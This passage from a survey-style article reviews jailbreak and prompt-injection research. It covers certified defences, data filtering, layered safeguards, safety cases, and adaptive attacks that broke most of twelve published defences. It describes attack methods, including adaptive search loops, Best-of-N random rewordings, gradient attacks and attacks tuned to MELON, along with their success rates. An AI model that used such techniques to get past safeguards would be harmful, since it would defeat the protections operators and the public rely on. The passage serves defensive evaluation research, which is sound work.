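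The one-in-a-billion figure remains correct, but it describes ordinary users. The system meets the average-case condition with ε at one in a billion but fails the worst-case condition. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem does not help, because it assumes the distribution of inputs is fixed before training, whereas the attacker chooses an input after the system is finished.

The example favors the attacker, since real systems may give less informative replies. If the replies revealed nothing, the search would be like guessing a cryptographic key. How hard a failure is to find therefore depends on what an attacker can learn from unsuccessful attempts, and can't be inferred from its rarity in ordinary use alone.

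Some evidence suggests that attackers can learn a lot. In tests on open models, Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an earlier study of simulated driving and walking, a targeted search needed 198 times fewer samples than random testing to find failures in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

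Forecasts of rare failures have the same limitation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they simulate attackers who do not adapt, so their forecasts don't cover someone who develops a new technique after the test.

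Conversely, an auditor who searches for difficult cases cannot use them to estimate average performance, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out. A developer therefore needs one test to estimate how often customers will receive false answers and another to estimate how easily a criminal could obtain a forbidden one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds that even the usual tests under attack produce an average. For example, an accuracy of 90% under attack does not show how easily the weakest cases fail.

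### Deliberate falsehoods and doubtful harms

Users can also provoke hallucinations on purpose. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that asks for the names of the members of an invented group, which has no true answer. A user may also do this for money. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which an airline was liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. A customer hoping for compensation might try many wordings until a company's assistant promises a refund that does not exist. The company then needs protection against the worst case, even though the failure is a hallucination.

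Some breaches of policy, on the other hand, matter only if they are common. A children's homework assistant that swears once in a billion replies is probably acceptable, even if a few teenagers manage to make it swear more often. The average failure rate is a sufficient measure when a single failure does little damage and nobody gains much by causing one. These conditions often hold for hallucination and seldom for the requests that worry developers most, though there are exceptions in both cases.

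"Harmful" is also harder to define than "false". A date of birth is either right or wrong, but whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful depends on what it enables a reader to do. Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on whether it is false, as when a model appears to comply with a forbidden request but makes up the content. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that standard evaluations count many such replies as successful jailbreaks.

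In one example, Mei and colleagues gave a model instructions for making a bomb and asked about a temperature in one of the steps. The model replied that the instructions did not specify one, but two established benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, still counted the reply as a successful jailbreak. The researchers propose stricter checks, including running generated code in an isolated environment and comparing scientific claims with reference answers from experts.

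Whether an invented recipe counts as a jailbreak depends on what the safeguard is for. If it is meant to deny criminals useful help, a recipe that does not work is a failed attack, though it might still injure someone who tries it. If it is meant to prevent abusive messages, an abusive message is a successful attack whether or not its content is accurate.

### A joint study of the two failures

Hallucinations and jailbreaks might also have a common cause inside the model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, looked for one in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two small open models from 2023 that accept images and text. Their theory concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects each part of the output. They represent a hallucination as attention shifted to the wrong part of the input, and a jailbreak as an increase in the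 probability of a forbidden reply.

In their first experiments, Jin and colleagues switched off the image input and ran two automatic searches on each of 50 commonsense questions, for 80 steps. One search changed the input to draw the model's attention to a chosen position, and the other changed text added to the input to make a chosen reply more likely. Both searches made progress and pushed the model in nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical directions.

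The researchers then tested whether a remedy for one failure also reduced the other. They used two methods designed to reduce hallucination and two designed to stop jailbreaks. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on one test of each kind were:

| Method | Designed for | Correct answers on HallusionBench | Harmful prompts that succeeded with the FigStep attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
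| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

Every method improved both scores, and this result also held with MiniGPT-4, with a second hallucination test and with a second attack method. Both hallucination remedies even stopped more jailbreak attempts than Goal Prioritization did, on both models and with both attack methods.

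The first experiments provide weaker support for a common cause than the high similarity suggests. Each search is designed to reduce its own measure of error, so progress in both is unsurprising. Also, one of the theory's two main results assumes that a certain weight in the hallucination measure is close to zero, while the other assumes that it is large. A more serious problem is that the "hallucinations" in these experiments came from a deliberate search. Jin and colleagues were comparing one attack with another, and ordinary users do not search for ways to misdirect a model's attention.

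The results in the table are more persuasive because they measure wrong answers and harmful replies directly. They may reflect a common mechanism or a general improvement in how carefully these models process their input. Either way, developers have reason to test each new remedy against both failures. But the tests used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to these defences, and even the most effective method let through 24% to 37% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and the attack.

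## Guarantees that can be proved, and what they leave out

Only test results supported the remedies in that study, so a new attack could still defeat them. Some researchers instead try to prove that a defence will withstand every attack of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated, bounded set can change a system's decision. The proof is useful only if real attackers stay within that set.

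### Randomized smoothing

The best-known method comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a way to turn any image classifier into one with a provable guarantee. The new classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the old classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The guarantee covers any change smaller than:

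R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and p_B is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies receive one label and 10% another. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker could shift 400 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each, out of 255, without exceeding that limit, and the label would provably stay the same.

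To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the most fragile classifier that fits the observed shares. With two labels, that classifier divides the images along a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. After a change of size s, it still gives the original label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) of the noisy copies, which is more than half whenever s is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so the method works on networks of any size.

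The cost is accuracy, because noise hides detail. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Size of change covered | Images labelled correctly and provably stable | Images labelled correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The classifier also has to estimate the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The developer can set that chance in advance.

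### Erasing what an attacker adds

Some jailbreaks consist of a plain forbidden request followed by a string of apparent nonsense that gets it past the safeguards. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a defence against such additions called erase-and-check. The developer chooses a maximum length d, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The procedure then has three steps:

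1. Run a filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any version of it.

The proof takes two lines. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the erased versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the procedure blocks the attacker's prompt.

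The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the added tokens and however much they know about the defence. But the procedure can only be as good as the filter is on plain requests. Kumar and colleagues found that the language model Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. A much smaller classifier they had trained for the task flagged all 120 requests they tested it on. The same percentages then hold for those requests with any added ending of up to d tokens. However, a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with the classifier missing up to about 2.5% of similar requests.

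One drawback is false alarms, since each erased version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb?" When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the procedure still passed about 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 as the filter and 98% using the small classifier.

The other drawback is that checking a prompt can take a long time. Guarding against an added ending of up to 20 tokens takes only 21 runs of the filter. But if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the defender has to try every combination of erasures, and a prompt of 30 tokens has about 768,000 versions with up to six tokens missing. Kumar and colleagues ran the small classifier on one powerful graphics chip and measured an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds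 for four and 28 seconds for six.

### Why rewording falls outside the proof

The erase-and-check guarantee holds only if the attacker's prompt contains the original request intact. If the attacker rephrases the request or translates it into Tamil, erasing parts of the prompt cannot recover the original. The filter then has to classify a new request, and the proof doesn't establish whether the filter will flag it.

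A certificate could in principle cover rewording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) defines a perfectly robust filter as one that gives the same verdict on a text and all of its paraphrases. It measures this with one language model that writes paraphrases and another that checks that the meaning has not changed. This can test a finite list of paraphrases, but a proof would need a precise rule for which sentences share a meaning, and nobody has one. If a language model made that decision instead, an attacker could look for paraphrases it misjudges.

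### The strongest certificates for language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied randomized smoothing to filters. They assume the attacker can replace any tokens in a prompt, up to a set number. The defence makes many copies of the prompt, masks or replaces random tokens in each, and runs the filter on every copy. With GPT-4o as the filter and 50 requests from AdvBench, the certificates covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens for masking and 2.02 for replacement. In a narrower setting, where the attacker could change only the part of a padded prompt after its first ten tokens, a filter based on Llama 3 reached about 6.5 tokens.

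The arithmetic of masking explains why these numbers are so small. Suppose that the defence masks each token with probability β and that the attacker has changed d tokens. A masked copy of the attacked prompt can match a masked copy of the original only if all d of those tokens are hidden, which has probability β^d. If the filter flags a share p of the original's copies, the guarantee for the attacked prompt is:

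share of copies flagged ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

At β = 0.1 and d = 3, β^d is 0.001, so the guarantee is empty unless the filter flags more than 99.9% of the original prompt's copies. Even a perfect filter is guaranteed to flag only 0.1% of the attacked prompt's copies, so the system has to block a prompt when a very small share of its copies is flagged. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000, and used a million copies of each request to calculate the certificates. With that threshold and β = 0.1, masking can't certify more than four changed tokens, however good the filter is. When the researchers raised the threshold to 10%, the average certificate in the cases they rechecked fell to zero.

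Larger certificates would also be a problem because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much two requests differ in meaning. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing about three tokens was enough, on average, to remove the harmful meaning from a request. A filter that blocked harmful requests and gave the same verdict after any four changes would therefore have to block some harmless requests too.

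Certificates for the model's own replies have similar limits. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in a prompt and combines the model's replies to the different versions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM's certificate assumes an attack always fails once enough characters have changed, which is rarely true in practice. The paper assumes instead that the attack then fails with high probability. This assumption is based on measurements of two known attack methods, and a new method might behave differently.

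*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that deletes random parts of the user's text and trains the model to cope with the gaps. It cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result rather than a proven limit, and the proof covers only a limited number of token changes to a prompt.

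Other certificates quantify the risk without limiting how an attacker may change a prompt. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a certificate that a reply is safe with probability at least 0.99 for prompts drawn from a specified distribution of harmful requests. This is an average-case guarantee, even though the prompts are hostile. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers similar certificates for AI models that check other models' output. Like the forecasts of rare failures, these certificates hold only while prompts come from the tested distribution.

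*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers a single fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in the model. If n sampled replies are all harmless, a tester can be 99% confident that the probability of a harmful one is at most 1 − 0.005^(1/n). For 10,000 replies, that limit is about 0.05%. The paper's main contribution is a lower limit on the same probability. The researchers search for harmful replies and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them, which proves that the probability of a harmful reply is at least that total.

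*BEAVER* (2025) used a related method on five models. It showed with 95% confidence that, in at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts, each model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from a leaked collection of Enron data.

### A bound for every prompt, on one topic

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt, including reworded ones. They achieve this by restricting what the system may talk about. A capable model reads the prompt and proposes a reply y. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic, then calculates how probable that reply is, G(y), without reading the prompt. The system sends the reply only if the capable model's own probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the reply's length in tokens and k is a setting. After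 T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. For every prompt x:

Pr[the system sends y in answer to x] ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The bound holds because the system sends y with at most the permitted probability on any one try, and T tries can multiply that probability by at most T. The attacker's choice of x does not affect the bound, because x does not appear on the right-hand side.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and a reply is 20 tokens long. If the guide model gives each token an average probability of one in a thousand, the bound is about 10^(−30). If the average is one in twenty, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The method therefore works best when forbidden text looks very different from permitted text, as when someone asks a health service's chatbot about tax fraud.

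A stricter bound makes the system reject more good answers. On a medical test, the model's score fell from 73.4% without restrictions to 66.7% when the probability of each off-topic reply in the researchers' sample was capped at one in 100,000, and to 47.7% at one in ten billion. The bound applies to each reply separately, so the many possible wordings of one forbidden answer could add up to a much larger probability. Emde and colleagues concede that the guide model captures little of a sentence's meaning and often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A medical chatbot with this certificate could still give dangerous medical advice, and a general assistant has no single topic to enforce.

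### Keeping instructions apart from data

AI agents can send emails or change files, but a developer can limit what they can do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ideas behind CaMeL.

One design divides the work between two models. A privileged model makes the plan and uses the tools, but never reads untrusted material directly. A quarantined model reads that material and returns values, such as a date or a name, but can't use tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email meeting notes to a colleague, and an outsider has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them elsewhere. The privileged model planned the task without reading the notes, so the hidden instruction can't add a step to the plan.

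The outsider might still corrupt a value, for example by planting a false email address for the colleague. The second idea is to label each piece of data with its origin and refuse to use it where that origin is not trusted. The assistant could then refuse to send the notes to any address it found inside them.

Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL achieved strong results on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for hidden instructions, but they also note drawbacks. A fixed division between two models is rigid, and developers often relax the rules about data to keep such systems usable. Even strict versions commonly allow small leaks, because whether a program finishes can reveal one bit of information.

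These rules protect an honest user from third parties, but they don't protect other people from a malicious user, because the system treats the user's request as the trusted instruction. If the user asks for a phishing email, the privileged model can plan and carry out the task without breaking any rule about untrusted data. A company could also add rules that bind the user, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the firm. Those rules would prevent certain actions, but they wouldn't prevent a harmful reply to the user.

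### Removing the knowledge

A model that has never learned something dangerous may be unable to reveal it, however clever the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. A program searched each document for suspicious terms. In one version, the researchers removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. In another, a classifier reviewed the suspicious documents in the final stage of training and put some back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

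The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed material. Their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers also retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after training.

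Filtering training data may work better for larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models then performed on medical text as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

However, *DETER* (2026) found that a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after retraining on only 100,000 tokens. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because predicting text is a different test from answering specialised questions. It does show that how durable filtering is depends on what is measured. Users of a hosted service can't retrain the model, so they can't undo the filtering this way.

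But users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. An assistant that can search the web might find such passages without the user's help. The researchers point out that the model adds less in these cases, because the user could have read the same source. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete, and says that this method probably has the same weakness.

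Filtering also removes knowledge that honest specialists need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the removed material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The safeguard would then depend partly on account checks.

### What a specification needs

Engineers prove that some programs work correctly for every input. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes *formal verification* as relying on a mathematical specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is short: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A proof can cover infinitely many lists because the program's few lines of code treat them all the same way.

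The proof is harder for language models because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of a few readable rules. Even if the proof were easy, specifying what counts as harmful would still be a problem. Nazeri and colleagues define the harmful replies as a set, but note that nobody can list its members, so they use a "safety oracle" instead. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and any proof that relies on it is subject to its mistakes.

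*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious approach with three parts: a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The paper argues that harm could be specified this way if someone formally defined both harm and causation. The world model for a robot arm might only need to describe movement within a room, but the one for a paragraph of chemistry would have to predict who will read it, what they already know and what they will do next. Developers can therefore verify a rule such as "never send data to this address" much sooner than "never help a poisoner".

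### Three layers at 1% each

Since no single safeguard is certain to work, developers combine several. Suppose that refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss together with a probability of:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one attack in a million. But the general formula uses conditional probabilities:

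Pr[all miss] = Pr[1 misses] × Pr[2 misses, given that 1 missed] × Pr[3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed]

Suppose the first layer misses 1% of attacks, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of the attacks that get past both. Then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% of attacks get through, or one in 250. That is 4,000 times the rate if each layer independently missed 1%, which would be one in a million. In the extreme case, all three layers miss the same 1% of attacks, for example because those attacks are in a language that none of the layers can handle, and the combined miss rate is still 1%.

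An attacker looks for these shared weaknesses. A disguise that works on one filter may well work on another that learned from similar examples. The attacker can also combine techniques, each aimed at a different layer.

Layered defenses help most when they fail for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do, and the combination resisted several attacks better than either method alone. But none of the defended models withstood an attack that combined retraining with dangerous passages in the prompt. A hosted service can add a different kind of protection by banning accounts that make repeated attempts, which limits the number of tries regardless of wording.

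### Safety cases

A developer can also argue that the remaining risk is tolerable, instead of trying to prove that every attack will fail. Shah and colleagues take the idea of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, which defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In what they call an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, and in a *control* case, that the safeguards keep a capable model's risk low.

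*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. Its central claim is that the developer's assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold. The case assumes that the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It would need a separate argument to cover attacks by an intelligence service.

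The developer first gives a red team a set of representative harmful requests and records how long its members take to get each one answered. Evaluators have begun to collect such times for released systems. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans, then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by making every stage take longer.

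Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and could get them in 30 days without safeguards, but getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. If one attacker in five would persist for 30 days but only one in fifty for 90, the safeguards cut the number who get all 300 answers by a factor of ten, even though every answer is still obtainable.

The case also has to allow for a universal jailbreak appearing after release. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues assumed all the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer who had promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

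Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and most of its inputs are expert judgements. The conclusion also depends on the red team being at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers and making similar requests. The researchers leave open the problem that if a few answers were enough to cause serious harm within days, the promised response time of a month would be too slow.

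## Experiments in which attackers adapt to the defence

A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe needs a red team that attacks at least as well as real criminals would. Many published tests don't meet that standard. Researchers often run old jailbreaks against a new defence and report the share it stops. Those jailbreaks worked on earlier models, and the designers may have trained the defence on them or on similar ones. A real attacker can study the finished defence and look for a new jailbreak, so the score against old ones usually overstates how strong the defence is.

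### The record from image recognition

Research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, first showed that defences can fail when attackers adapt to them. Several groups had built detectors based on properties that seemed to distinguish altered images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, from seven recent papers. Many missed altered images even when the attacker did not know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each detector, they broke all ten, because the detectors relied on properties of older attacks that new attacks could avoid.

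In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine more defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and broke most of them. Many of these defences hid the gradient, the signal that standard attack programs follow to find inputs that cause errors. Those inputs still existed, and an attacker who understood how the defence worked could find them another way.

Adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while it is learning and trains it to resist, has held up better. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), it gives meaningful robustness only if the developer keeps optimising the attacks against the current version of the model, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. In February 2025, over ten years after researchers described such attacks, Anthropic knew of no fully robust deep-learning model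 in production.

### One forbidden word

A language model's defence may fail because the defence itself is flawed or because its definition of harm is. The purple experiment rules out the second cause by treating the word "purple" as the harmful output, since anyone can check whether a reply contains it. Kim and colleagues still broke every defence they tried that relied on training the model or screening its prompts.

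Each round of training made the attacker's search longer, but the weakness remained. For one model, the researchers needed an attack string of 20 tokens and 100 search steps before any training. After ordinary training against the word, they needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps. After further training on attack strings, they needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps, 23 times as many steps as before any training.

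Kim and colleagues also tested three defences, which reword the prompt, add sample refusals to it, or block it if its text is statistically unusual. On the model Vicuna, all three kept "purple" out of every reply when the researchers used attack strings made without these defences in mind. After the researchers adapted their attacks, the share of replies without "purple" fell to 37.5% for rewording and 6.7% for each of the others. To get past the block on unusual text, they only had to make the whole prompt look more ordinary than a genuine one.

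These attackers had full access to small models of about seven billion parameters, so the figures do not apply to a hosted service. The figures do show that a vague definition of harm cannot be the only reason defences fail.

Checking the output worked, as it must when the filter only has to detect a single word. The same method gives perfect scores on some standard safety tests, but those results are less reassuring. One of these tests uses an automatic scorer to decide whether a reply is toxic. When Kim and colleagues used that scorer as a filter, measured toxicity fell to zero, from between 32% and 92% depending on the model. The filter could not fail because it used the test's own definition of toxicity. Definitions can also be too broad. The classifier that HarmBench uses to recognise harmful replies rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

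*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for secrets hidden in a model's instructions. An automated attacker that learned from its failures eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. When ordinary program code checked each reply before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, their average success rate is at most about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. A secret is probably easier to check for than dangerous advice, because the developer knows exactly what to look for.

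### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who work at several organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Their attacks share a simple loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

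- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write better attacks.
- Search methods have a language model revise the best attempts so far, over many generations.
- Human red-teamers rely on their own judgement and ingenuity.

Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreak requests. One, called RPO, adds protective text to the prompt, and the attacks succeeded on 98% of requests. The other was circuit breaking, the training method that O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, and the attacks succeeded on 100%. The other ten defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party attacks an innocent user. Their results are indirect evidence about malicious users, though many of them rely on extra instructions, further training and filters,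 as jailbreak defences do.

The researchers tested eight of these ten on a common set of 80 scenarios, in which an attacker tries to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is itself a specially trained model, and the adaptive search succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios. The results for the other seven, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, were:

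| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
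| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard did best against the adaptive search, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in just under 50% with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these success rates.

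Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any action that occurs in both runs as a sign of attack. In one test on a Llama model, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without being told about MELON. When the researchers supplied the published description and code, the search soon found inputs that had different effects in the two runs, and it succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

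The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest attack of each kind against a range of defences on a small open model. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attack and 41.8% for the adaptive one. A different team with a different budget would have measured a different gap, so even an adaptive result depends on the attacker as well as the defence.

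Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan before reading untrusted material, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. The poor results therefore cover only defences that depend on a model recognising an attack.

In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people might try a scenario that the program tried once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

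The researchers checked successful attacks by hand, because automated attacks sometimes exploit errors in the scoring program instead of breaking the defence. One confirmed success refutes a claim that a defence always works, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it does. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the best result an evaluator can report is that a serious attempt to break it failed.

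### What repeated attempts add

Most of the human submissions failed. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. But people could keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attacker who succeeds on 11.1% of attempts needs six attempts for an even chance of success, while one who succeeds on 0.4% needs about 173. MELON made the attack much slower, which would matter a great deal on a service that closed accounts after 20 failed attempts, because an attacker limited to 20 tries would succeed less than 8% of the time.

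Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repetition. They took 159 harmful requests and sent versions of each with random superficial changes until the model complied or they reached 10,000 attempts. The method did not use earlier failures to choose the next change, but it eventually worked on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. A single unaltered request to Claude had worked 0.6% of the time. On GPT-4o, a hundred attempts per request were enough for about half the requests and cost about $9 in total.

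The measured curves rise more slowly than the formula suggests. With Claude, at least one of 100 attempts succeeded on 41% of requests. If every request had been equally difficult, the chance of success per attempt, p, would have been about 0.53%, and 1,000 attempts would have succeeded on 99.5% of requests. Even after 10,000 attempts, none had succeeded on 22% of requests.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The formula describes each request well, but some requests are far harder than others. Suppose that half of them have a p of 1% and the other half a p of one in 100,000. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on about 32% of all requests, nearly all of them easy. After 10,000 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on all the easy requests but only about a tenth of the hard ones, or about 55%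 of the total.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the overall success rate for many models:

−log(success rate) ≈ a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that depend on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a curve of this shape requires the very hard requests to follow a particular pattern, with enough of them close to p = 0. The smallest model in the data, Llama 3 8B, lacked that pattern. Every request eventually succeeded against it, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

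An evaluator can use such curves to estimate what a more persistent attacker would achieve. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a standard statistical model for probabilities. The share of requests still unbroken then falls in proportion to N^(−α). If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

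Feng and colleagues also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation succeeded less often than another method on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one attempt per request can therefore mislead a developer about which attack is more dangerous.

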